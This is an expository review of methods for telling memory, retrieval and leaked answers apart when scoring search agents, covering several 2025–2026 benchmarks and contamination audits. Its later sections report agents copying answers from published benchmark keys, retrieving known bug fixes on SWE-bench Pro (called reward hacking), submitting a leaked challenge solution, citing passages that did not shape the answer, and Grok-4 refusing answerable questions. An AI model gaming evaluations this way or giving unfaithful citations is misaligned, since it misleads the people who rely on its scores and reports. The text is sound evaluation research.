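The size of the falls suggests that losing remembered answers doesn't fully explain them. GLM 5.1 fell by 34.1 points, but it had solved only 23.3% of the older questions from memory in four tries. The fall is larger than the closed-book score for five of the six models with both figures, all except MiniMax. Partial knowledge that guides the search may explain some of the rest. The new questions could also be harder to search for in ways that the human test didn't detect.

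The team also suggests that the models whose BrowseComp scores depended most on memory fell the most. The evidence for this is thin, because MiniMax had by far the highest closed-book score but fell slightly less than GLM 5.1.

### Did the rankings really change?

The models ranked somewhat differently on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if the order were the same, was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. The team concludes that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict how well a model searches for new information.

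Much of the change comes from DeepSeek V3.2, which ranks last of 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The scores in the table give a correlation of 0.77 between the two benchmarks, slightly above the published figure, and leaving out DeepSeek V3.2 raises it to 0.92. BrowseComp then predicts the order of models on LiveBrowseComp slightly better than on BrowseComp-ZH, where the correlation is 0.86.

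DeepSeek V3.2's older scores may also come from a different setup. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same scores, 51.4% on BrowseComp and 65.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, and takes them from the developers' report. If the LiveBrowseComp team did the same, part of the model's rise could reflect a change in search software. With only 335 questions, scores are uncertain by up to about 5 points, so small differences in rank mean little.

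The team also found a difference in run length. On BrowseComp, agents settled many questions within very few turns, but these short runs largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp. The team sees the short runs as quick checks of remembered answers. Some probably were, but screening out easy questions may also have removed some that a few good searches could answer. Comparing the short BrowseComp runs with each model's closed-book answers would show how many were on questions the model could already answer.

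### Invented facts and automatically written questions

Recent facts eventually end up in training data. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by inventing facts about the future. Its benchmark, Mind-ParaWorld, has 1,608 questions about made-up events involving real teams, companies and celebrities. One question is whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund gives more playing time to the under-21 players who transfer between them over two seasons. In the invented world, Dortmund signs 19-year-old Ethan Graham in January 2027 and plays him for 1,830 minutes, so the answer is Dortmund.

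No web pages exist about these events, so a language model acts as the search engine and writes four news items for each query. It has a complete list of the facts required for the answer, and reveals one only when a query is specifically about that fact. Queries that combine several facts return only vague commentary. The software can therefore record exactly which of the required facts an agent has found.

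Given all the facts and no search tool, eight models answered between 67.2% and 91.0% of the questions correctly. When agents had to search without help, the best answered 38.6% correctly and found only 34.9% of the facts on average. Accuracy rose as agents found more of the facts. Most of the lost accuracy on this benchmark therefore comes from failing to collect the evidence.

Some of that loss comes from how the simulated search engine handles queries. Advising Qwen3-32B to ask for one fact at a time raised its accuracy from 18.4% to 27.2%, and the share of facts it found from 12.3% to 24.0%. A real search engine might have answered some of the broader queries.

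Invented facts also don't rule out guessing. Youtu Agent 7B made fewer than one search per question and found 0.7% of the facts, but still answered 5.5% of the questions correctly. A random guess would be right half the time on the question about Manchester United and Dortmund.

EvoBrowseComp uses real facts, as LiveBrowseComp does, but language models write the questions. The models search the live web for facts from 2026 onwards, check them against other sources, and combine them with older, less well-known facts. Each answer must depend on a recent fact. The benchmark has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) also generates its questions automatically from recent news articles.

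Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of EvoBrowseComp's English questions with tools and 9.0% without them. On the Chinese questions, it scored 38.3% with tools and 14.0% without. Most other models scored below 5% without tools, so memory and guessing add little to their scores, but the Chinese result shows that a model can answer some recent questions without tools. Wang and colleagues plan to update the benchmark each year by removing questions that most of the leading models can answer without tools and writing new ones about newer facts.

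Writing the questions automatically makes such updates easier, but some questions contain errors. People checked 400 of the questions against their supporting evidence, and about one in eight failed at least one check. A correct answer to a faulty question may count as wrong.

EvoBrowseComp also stops agents after 40 tool calls, which can lower scores for reasons unrelated to memory. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, the same model exceeded the limit on 38.8% of the same questions and scored 34.5%, so the 16.5% score can't be a sign that it knew less.

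## Correct answers from unlisted files and from published answer keys

When an agent answers correctly without retrieving the annotated evidence, it may have found the answer in a file the annotators didn't list or in a published copy of the benchmark that includes the answers, rather than recalling it from memory. These two cases require different corrections to the scores.

### One simulation, two output files

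In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested agents that get their evidence by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. An agent writes an input file describing, for example, pure water with a little sulfuric acid added. It then runs the simulation and looks up the quantity needed to answer the question.

Each run produces a report, which can be very long. The agent can also have the program write chosen quantities to a second file with more digits. In the sulfuric acid example, the report gives a pH of 2.751 and the second file gives 2.75065.

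In one analysis, GPT-5.4 had to supply a number for each of 145 questions. After each simulation, it received an index of the report's sections and could open the ones it wanted. It answered 59.3% of the questions correctly. Without tools, it got 1.4% right (two questions) when told to answer directly and 2.8% (four questions) when told to reason first.

On 97 of the 145 questions, GPT-5.4 opened no part of the report and instead read a file that its own simulation had written. Of those 97 answers, 87 have more digits than the report prints, which also suggests that they came from the file, since an agent can't get 2.75065 from a printed 2.751. Memory is an unlikely source because a model that can't recall the rounded value is even less likely to recall the longer one.

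Suppose an annotator had listed only the report as evidence, and opening any part of it counted as finding the evidence. The 145 questions would then divide as follows:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened part of the report | 31 | 17 | 48 |
| Opened none of it | 55 | 42 | 97 |
| Total | 86 | 59 | 145 |

By this count, GPT-5.4 was right without the evidence on 55 questions, or 38% of the total. The two tests without tools produced at most six correct answers between them, so memory could explain only a few of the 55. If the second file were added to the evidence set, most of the 55 would count as cases where the model found the evidence and answered correctly. MADQA's minimal evidence sets can understate grounding in the same way.

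An unlisted file isn't always good evidence, though. In some of the study's other runs, the agent answered from an unlisted file that contained a different quantity from the one in the question, such as the logarithm of a concentration-like measure. Someone correcting an evidence set therefore has to check that the file contains the needed value.

### What it costs to make the agent fetch the report

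The main comparison in the study used 158 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the tool pasted the report into the agent's context, cutting out the middle if it was longer than 100,000 characters. In the other, the agent received only the index and had to open the parts it needed. Here is how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when agents had to retrieve the report:

| Model | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
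|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −11.3 | −18.0 to −4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7.9 | −14.9 to −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 | −5.5 to 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.5 | −3.8 to 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.6 | −3.8 to 2.5 |

The result for GPT-5.2 isn't statistically significant after correction for testing five models, but a second experiment gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues took GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions and stopped each one at its first successful simulation. They then continued each run three times with the report in context and three times with only the index, without allowing new simulations. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the index, a difference of 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). Both versions started from the same simulation, so the difference in accuracy must have come from what the agent read and how it used it.

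To find where the loss occurred, they re-ran all 11,007 simulator calls that the agents had made. For each run they checked whether the simulation produced the correct value, whether that value reached the agent, and whether the agent then chose the correct option. For GPT-5.2, the results in percent were:

| Step | Report in context | Report to be retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation produced the correct value | 65.0 | 62.5 |
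| If so, the agent saw it | 96.6 | 90.7 |
| If so, the agent answered correctly | 95.3 | 82.4 |

The largest drop is in the last step, where the agent had the right number but chose the wrong option. The options for the sulfuric acid question include 2.750 and 2.751. GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in its own file, truncated it to three decimal places instead of rounding, and chose 2.750. When truncating would lead to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option 26 times out of 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once out of 35.

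Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem is which file the agent reads, and that poor rounding alone doesn't explain the loss. An instruction on how to round didn't help, and GPT-5.2 still chose the truncated option in 17 of 25 such cases. When told to answer from the report, the GPT models almost never skipped it, and they answered correctly about 99% of the time once they had seen the right value.

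Still, rounding errors account for most of the loss for GPT-5.2. When Zhang and colleagues counted truncated answers as correct, its loss shrank from 8.4 points to 2.8. The loss for GPT-5.1 shrank only from 10.8 to 8.5, so most of it must have had other causes.

GPT-5.4's average accuracy stayed about the same when it had to retrieve the report, even though it skipped the report in 41.8% of runs and often cut off digits. Its simulations also produced the correct value more often, which roughly offset the loss. When GPT-5.4 was instructed to use the report, its accuracy rose to 81.6%, about 8 points higher than in either of the original conditions.

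The tests without answer options don't show a similar disadvantage. Their grader accepted any number close enough to the correct one, so extra digits did no harm. GPT-5.4 answered 57% of questions correctly when it skipped the report and 65% when it opened some of it. With so few questions, the difference could be chance. The study has no comparison run of these questions with the report in context.

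### Answer keys on the open web

An agent searching the open web can find the benchmark itself. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* by testing three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, require permission to open, but other users had uploaded copies that anyone could read, answers included.

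The team logged the address of every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if an address contained both "huggingface" and a form of the benchmark's name, such as "hle". This check flagged about 3.4% of HLE questions for each agent, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions, and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA attempts. The paper's summary gives about 3% for the three benchmarks, which fits HLE best.

The check misses copies on other sites or under other names, and it could flag an unrelated dataset about athletes, because "athlete" contains "hle". A matching address also doesn't prove that the agent read the answer, though in some logs it almost certainly did. In one, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, compared it with the one in an open copy of HLE, and replaced its wrong answer with the published one.

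On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on flagged questions than on the others. Since the flagged questions might have been easier, the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This is much better evidence that the copies affected the answers, because it compares results on the same questions. The team also selected the questions by what the agents retrieved, regardless of whether they answered correctly, so the result avoids the selection problem of the DBAgent test, which started only from correct answers.

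The first comparison alone would have missed an effect on GPQA. Agents were no more accurate on the flagged questions than on the rest, but blocking the site still lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the flagged questions.

The effect on overall scores is small. If the 15% is in percentage points, blocking the site would lower an HLE score by about half a point, since only 3.4% of questions are affected. Han and colleagues point out that 3% can matter on HLE because o3 leads o4-mini by only 2.2 points. But the change in the score is smaller than the share of questions with a leak, because agents answer some of those questions correctly without it.

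Leaks from other sites could add to this. Limiting searches to pages from before each benchmark's release also lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA. But that limit removes useful new pages along with leaked answers, and the date filter is unreliable on pages without dates. The team also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2025, and these almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face.

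### Leaks that laboratories reported in 2026

A March 2026 update to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes leaks on BrowseComp. An improved check flagged 11 answers from a multi-agent system as "unintended solutions". When Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran the 11 questions, the system got eight of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

For its single-agent result, Anthropic instead marked three flagged answers as wrong without rerunning the questions. It does the same on HLE, where it blocks known sources of leaks, has a Claude model review every transcript, and checks the flagged ones by hand. This gives agents no credit for copying, but it can also deny them credit for questions they could have answered without the leak. The eight correct reruns suggest that such questions are common, although the sample is tiny and the agents might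 have found another leak. Anthropic was still using this procedure on HLE in September 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1.

Leaks are much more common on some coding benchmarks. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro by the coding-tool company Cursor. Agents on this benchmark have to fix bugs that developers have already fixed, so the solution is often online. Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewing model judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. When Cursor hid the project's history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

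These figures imply that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix and succeeded on about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points without that access, so it could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks on its own. This estimate is rough because the auditing model may have made mistakes and the restrictions also removed legitimate documentation. Still, as on HLE and BrowseComp, agents often retrieved a solution they didn't need. Copying was widespread, but the title's claim that it is "swamping" real progress is stronger than these numbers support for Opus 4.8.

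### Tracing an answer through the log

A reviewer can start by finding where the answer first appears in the run. If the agent states the answer before any tool has returned it, the answer came from memory, reasoning or a guess. If it first appears in a tool result, the reviewer can open that result and see what kind of source it is. In a run described by NIST, the US standards agency, GPT-5 downloaded an online write-up of a security challenge. The download contained the secret string that counts as the solution, and GPT-5 submitted that string in its next turn.

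| Source of the answer | What to look for in the log | What to do with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted file | A file the agent read contains the needed value | Add the file to the evidence set |
| Published answer key | A retrieved page contains the benchmark question and its answer | Block the page and run the question again |
| Memory | The agent states the answer before any tool returns it | Compare with a run without tools |

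Evidence that an agent relied on what it retrieved doesn't show that it did any research, because an answer copied from a key can be fully grounded. Adding the key to the evidence set would make this worse, because the agent would also get full marks for retrieval.

A page can also be a leak on one benchmark and proper evidence on another. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak: a search result whose URL names the benchmark, a page that gives the question's background, and a page with both the question and its answer. The second kind includes the article on which the question is based. Finding that article may be the whole task on BrowseComp, but on a test of reasoning it may spare the agent the work that the test is meant to measure.

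Searching the log for the answer doesn't work when the agent has to calculate it. The total permit revenue in the MADQA question about Minnesota may not appear in any document, so a checker has to look for the yearly figures. Numbers can also match by accident. Zhang and colleagues read 58 runs themselves and disagreed with their automatic labels on six. In five of these, the matching number belonged to a different step or solution in the simulation.

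Agents can also get multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On the questions about simulations, between 5% and 31% of the correct numeric answers, depending on the model and condition, came from runs in which the agent never saw the correct value. In most of these runs, the agent got a wrong result and chose the option nearest to it. Guessing correctly is much harder without options. Without tools, GPT-5.4 was right on up to 34.2% of the multiple-choice questions but at most 2.8% of those that asked for a number.

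A correct answer given without tools may not be memorized. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 24.0% on BrowseComp with no tools and extended thinking turned off, but some responses were long and worked through candidates step by step. Among the shorter responses, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorization than the full score.

The hardest case is an agent that has memorized the answer but gives it only after a search returns it. Small differences between sources can help, as the extra digits did in the simulation study. On OfficeQA, an answer that matches a revised figure may show which issue of the Treasury Bulletins the agent used. When every source gives the same value, evaluators have to rerun the question several times with and without the source, because a single changed answer could be due to chance.

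## Scores that credit an answer only with its evidence

Some benchmarks count a correct answer only if the agent also found evidence for it. Such a score measures *b* in the table of four outcomes, and the rest of the table can be calculated from *b*, *h* and accuracy.

### Three early rules

An early example comes from *FEVER* (2018), a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. A system labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and submits the sentences that justify the label. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest on this dataset. A correct label earned a point only if the submitted sentences included at least one complete evidence set. Submitting extra sentences did not lower the score.

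Two of the entries labeled almost the same share of claims correctly (57.45% and 57.32%), but their FEVER scores were 49.06% and 22.89%. The first entry's evidence recall was 75.89% and the second's only 12.08%, which explains most of the difference. The FEVER score doesn't measure only *b*, because claims labeled as lacking enough information need no evidence. These claims make up a third of the test, so a system that gives every claim that label scores 33.33% without retrieving anything.

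Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, chose a softer rule. A system gives an answer and names the sentences that support it, and each question gets a joint F1:

joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Answer precision and recall measure word overlap with the reference answer, so an exact answer scores 1 on both. If a system gives an exact answer but names only half of the needed sentences and no others, its evidence precision is 1, its evidence recall is 0.5 and its joint F1 is 0.67. When the HotpotQA paper's model had to search Wikipedia, it scored 34.40% for answers, 40.69% for evidence and 17.85% jointly.

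Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) illustrate a drawback of partial credit in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*. In their example, a model answers correctly but names only one of the two needed sentences, along with an irrelevant one. Its joint F1 is 0.5, even though the missing sentence contains the answer.

In *KILT*, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) went back to all-or-nothing credit. KILT combines eleven datasets and ties them to one copy of Wikipedia. If a question needs R pages, R-precision is the fraction of them that appear in the system's top R results. An answer earns its points only if R-precision is 1. The rule counts retrieved pages whether or not the model used them.

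Here are the results for an early RAG system on three of the datasets, in percent. The last two rows are calculated from the others:

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (exact match) | 44.39 | 71.27 | 26.97 |
| Average R-precision | 59.49 | 48.68 | 30.59 |
| KILT score | 32.69 | 38.13 | 3.21 |
| Right without the listed pages on top | 11.70 | 33.14 | 23.76 |
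| Listed page on top but answer wrong | 26.80 | 10.55 | unknown |

On the first two datasets, a single page is enough, so average R-precision equals *h* and the whole table of outcomes can be calculated. On HotpotQA, every question needs two pages. Average R-precision there includes partial credit and doesn't equal *h*, so the last cell can't be calculated.

The 33.14% for TriviaQA could come largely from memory, since BART, which has no search, answered 32.39% of the questions correctly. But it could also come from pages that nobody had listed. Petroni and colleagues paid people to look for more pages for Natural Questions, but not for TriviaQA.

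The HotpotQA score is so low partly because the rule is strict. If the second needed page is ranked third, the answer scores zero, even if the model read both needed pages. The rule also can't be applied directly to search agents, because an agent that makes 20 searches has 20 rankings. A KILT-style score for agents needs a different condition, such as having retrieved every needed file at some point in the run.

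With that condition, the two agents in the earlier ten-question example get different scores. Both found the evidence for questions 1 to 6 and had an accuracy of 0.6. The first agent answered questions 1 to 6 correctly, so its score stays at 0.6. The second answered questions 5 to 10 correctly but gets credit only for 5 and 6, so its score falls to 0.2.

The score doesn't show why the second agent got questions 7 to 10 right, and 0.2 is too low if it used unlisted copies of the evidence. The first agent's 0.6 doesn't prove that it based its answers on the evidence, since it may have searched for answers it already remembered.

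*Compiled Memory* (2026) still uses a version of joint F1 as its main measure for GPT-4o on HotpotQA. An early attempt to improve the model's instructions focused only on how it derived answers. Answer F1 rose but evidence F1 fell, a drop that accuracy alone would not have shown. MADQA instead reports accuracy and citation scores separately.

### Scoring search, use of evidence and refusal separately

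*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICLR conference, introduces WebDetective, a benchmark that also scores refusals. It has 200 questions about a modified copy of Wikipedia. In one, the agent must identify Kane Cornes's father. The direct link is missing, so the agent has to go from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband, Graham Cornes. The agent can reach each page only from the one before it.

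A question counts as "knowledge sufficient" if the agent had every fact in this chain. A fact on a page the agent didn't visit counts as known if the model can fill in a blank for it, such as the name of Kane's brother. A question also qualifies if another language model can answer it from the pages the agent visited, even if they form a different chain.

The scores are then:

knowledge score = sufficient questions / all questions

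utilization precision = sufficient and right / questions answered

utilization recall = sufficient and right / sufficient questions

refusal precision = refused and insufficient / questions refused

refusal recall = refused and insufficient / insufficient questions

Each precision and recall pair gives an F1 score. The generation score is the average of the two F1 scores, multiplied by the knowledge score. Without this multiplication, an agent could score well by searching very little and refusing nearly everything.

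GPT-5 and Grok-4 both answered 50.5% of the questions correctly. Their published scores imply these counts:

| Number of questions (of 200) | GPT-5 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, answered correctly | 88 | 84 |
| Sufficient, wrong or refused | 70 | 64 |
| Insufficient, answered correctly | 13 | 17 |
| Insufficient, wrong or refused | 29 | 35 |
| All wrong answers | 96 | 50 |
| All refusals | 3 | 49 |

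GPT-5's utilization precision is 88/197 and its recall is 88/158, which gives an F1 of about 50%. It refused three questions, only two of which were among the 42 insufficient questions, so its refusal F1 is about 9%, compared with 37.6% for Grok-4. Grok-4 also has the highest generation score in the study, 34.71%, compared with 23.21% for GPT-5.

The separate scores are useful here because two agents with the same accuracy differ greatly in how often they mislead the user, and neither accuracy nor a KILT-style score would show this difference. However, Grok-4 was sometimes too cautious, since 30 of its 49 refusals were on questions it had enough evidence to answer.

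Accuracy ranged from 12.5% to 56.0% across 25 models, all from 2025. Song and colleagues conclude that using evidence is a bigger problem than finding it. GPT-5's results seem to support this, because it failed on 70 questions where it had sufficient knowledge and only 29 where it did not.

But an agent can be scored as having sufficient evidence without having retrieved all of it. An agent that never visited Chad's page still counts as having the fact if the model can fill in the blank afterwards, even though it may never have searched for a brother during the run. Some of the 70 failures could therefore be failures to search in the right direction. Scoring sufficiency again using only the visited pages, which the team already logs, would show how many.

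GPT-5 may have remembered the answers to some of the 13 questions it got right without sufficient knowledge. The team removed questions that Qwen3-235B could answer from memory, but GPT-5 may know facts that Qwen3-235B does not. The formula for utilization precision treats all 13 answers as wrong.

### Keeping the answering model fixed

Another way to separate search from answering is to have the same model write every answer, as *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, July 2026) does. A main agent splits the question into sub-questions, and sub-agents search for each one and write short reports. A fixed model then answers from the question, the sub-questions and the reports. If accuracy changes when the main agent or the sub-agents change, the difference must come from what the answering model received.

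Qwen3-32B was chosen as the answering model partly because it could answer fewer questions without retrieval. On its own, it gave exactly the reference answer on 18.58% of 3,869 test questions, compared with 36.65% for DeepSeek. If the model can already answer a question, a good search and a useless one can get the same score, so a model that can answer more questions unaided would hide more of the differences between searches.

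They also left out 256 questions that the main agent answered without searching, 182 of them from PopQA, a dataset of simple factual questions. Results on the rest depended mostly on the main agent. Replacing Qwen3-1.7B with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the main agent raised exact match from 27.86% to 39.18%. Making the same replacement in the sub-agents as well raised it only to 41.77%.

One question is who the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, was. DeepSeek's queries were for his father and then for his father's mother. Qwen3-1.7B's first query was for his mother. The sub-agent identified her correctly, but the search was then on the wrong side of the family.

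Cai and colleagues attribute the 11-point gain to better splitting of questions, but some of it could come from DeepSeek's memory. DeepSeek can recall many of the answers, and the answering model sees the sub-questions DeepSeek writes. The instructions forbid adding guesses to these sub-questions, but a remembered name could still appear in one. One could check whether every name in a sub-question had already appeared in the original question or in an earlier report.

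Qwen3-32B could have remembered up to nearly half of the answers the system got right (18.58% against 39.18%). The fixed model is therefore better for comparing two search systems than for measuring how many answers depend on the search.

### Why a citation doesn't prove use

Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that the pages submitted to KILT could come from a different system than the one that wrote the answer. A single model can also answer from memory and then attach a page that fits the answer.

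In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term "post-rationalization" for citing a document that supports an answer but did not influence it. If a model says that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so, the citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the document influenced the answer.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) tested for this by altering what the model read. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first answered questions from five passages, citing one passage for each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the sentence had not cited, left the cited passage in place, and ran the model again.

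When first asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model cited an article about Heath Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

| Dataset | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 (14.0%) |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 (9.1%) |
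| HAGRID | 64 of 433 (14.8%) |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 (2.9%) |

The added words caused these moves. Without them, the input is identical to the original, and because the model ran without randomness, it would give the same answer and citation. Wallat and colleagues had reported a rate of 57% in a similar test on another model, Command R+. They had no control run and counted only runs in which the copied statement reappeared, so the two rates aren't comparable.

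A control can change the conclusion. In a variant of the test, Khan and Bhuyan added the words to passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without the added words, the model cited those passages somewhere in 100% of answers, because they had been selected for being cited. With the added words, it cited them somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new answers, which would look like a large effect without the control.

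Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None had a clearly lower rate, and one was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising, since the rewards didn't depend on citations. They turned off the agents' search tools to give every model the same passages, so the agents might cite differently when they can search.

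Khan and Bhuyan describe the result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based datasets. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites. It doesn't show that one in seven unaltered citations is unfaithful, or that the model answered from memory. The model could have learned the actor's name from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong number. As Khan and Bhuyan point out, the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so citing it could also be a literal way of following the instruction to use the passages. A citation that stays the same also doesn't prove that the model used the cited passage.

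Testing whether an answer depends on the cited text requires changing or removing that text. Schuff and colleagues did this in 2020 with an older model that copies its answers from ten paragraphs. They removed up to four of the sentences the model had marked as support, starting with the one it rated most relevant. The answer changed on 77.06% of questions, compared with 16.39% when they removed up to four sentences the model had rated irrelevant.

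The named sentences clearly mattered much more than the others, but on about 23% of questions the model gave the same answer without them. It may still have used them to reach its original answer. Schuff and colleagues also built a model that could answer only from the sentences it selected, and it kept its answer on about 14% of questions when those sentences were removed. It could then select other sentences that led to the same answer.

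A language model can also answer from memory, as in the DBAgent test, where about a third of the correct answers stayed correct after all the evidence was deleted. Changing the evidence instead of deleting it would be more informative. In the rent example, an evaluator could add $10 to the new rent in the landlord's notice. If the agent's answer also goes up by $10, it must have used the notice, because it can't remember an amount the evaluator made up. The evaluator would have to change every copy, or the agent might see the conflict and trust another file.

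### Objections to joint scores

A joint score gives no credit for a correct answer if its evidence is valid but not listed by the annotators. This was already a problem in FEVER. After the contest, volunteers checked evidence that systems had submitted for 618 claims and found 308 valid evidence sets missing from the original annotations. The rate for the whole dataset is probably lower, because they had sampled claims that systems often got wrong, but the omissions were common enough to affect scores.

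Listing more evidence helps, but people don't always agree on what is sufficient. KILT's annotators raised the average number of supporting pages for Natural Questions from 1 to 1.57. Their agreement was 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The alternative is to judge whatever the agent read, as WebDetective does. One of its questions is which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The listed route goes through the single "Jonathan David", but an agent can also find the album in the band's discography. A model judging whether the pages the agent read are sufficient might already know the album, so it should first have to answer the question without them. A judge that knows less is also preferable, for the same reason as in the fixed-answerer design.

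Another objection is that users may not care where a correct answer came from. Someone who asks for the capital of Germany is well served by a model that remembers it. Under KILT's rule, that answer gets the same zero as a wrong one if the listed page isn't ranked first. This is a good reason not to use a joint score as the only measure of how useful an agent is.

This objection is weaker when the user has to check the answer or when the facts change. Remembering last year's rent doesn't help someone asking about this year's. The agent may also be as confident in a wrong memory as in a correct one, and without evidence the user can't tell them apart. Publishing accuracy beside the joint score lets readers decide how much the evidence matters for their purpose.

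Rules made for evidence on one or two pages also work badly when the evidence is spread over many files. If a question needs ten files and an agent has a 90% chance of finding each, independently of the others, it will find all ten only 35% of the time. An all-or-nothing rule therefore gives a fairly thorough search a low score. Requiring only one supporting file would be much too lenient, because an agent could get credit for a sum after finding only one of its ten figures.

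Requiring every listed file is also wrong when many of them repeat the same fact. FEVER handles this by accepting any one of several complete sets, but the number of sets grows quickly. If a question needs two facts and each appears in three files, nine different pairs of files would be enough. It is simpler to list the facts and count the evidence as found when the agent has at least one file for each. The clue-by-clue markings in BrowseComp-Plus should make this possible.

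### What a report of results should include

The most useful thing to publish is a record for each question, with the files the agent retrieved, opened and cited, its answer, and the judge's verdict. Anyone can then calculate *b* or a joint score, or correct the evidence set and rescore the runs, which averages don't allow. If the benchmark's questions must stay secret, publishing the four counts for each agent is still much better than publishing two averages.

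An evaluation should report recall beside F1 so that readers can tell missing evidence from harmless extra files. It should state whether both scores count files the agent retrieved, opened or cited. It should also give the share of questions for which the agent had sufficient evidence, because average recall and average F1 don't show it.

Two additional runs, one closed-book and one with the evidence supplied directly, help explain the failures. Both should use the agent's own model (unlike the GPT-4o test on BrowseComp-Plus) and the same questions and judge as the main experiment. Neither involves searching, so both should cost much less than the main experiment.

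The combined results suggest where to look:

| Outcome with search | Result of the additional run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the evidence | Closed-book answer also right | Memory or a guess |
| Right without the evidence | Closed-book answer wrong | Unlisted evidence, or memory that helped only during the search |
| Found but wrong | Right when given the evidence | An unopened file, distracting results or an unfinished run |
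| Found but wrong | Wrong when given the evidence | Misreading, faulty reasoning or an error in the reference answer |
| Found and right | Closed-book answer also right | The answer may not have depended on the evidence |
| Found and right | Closed-book answer wrong | The agent probably needed the evidence |

Evaluators should repeat each run several times. For the questions in the fifth row, more runs can't establish whether the answer was grounded. To test that, the evaluator would have to change the evidence, as with the altered rent.
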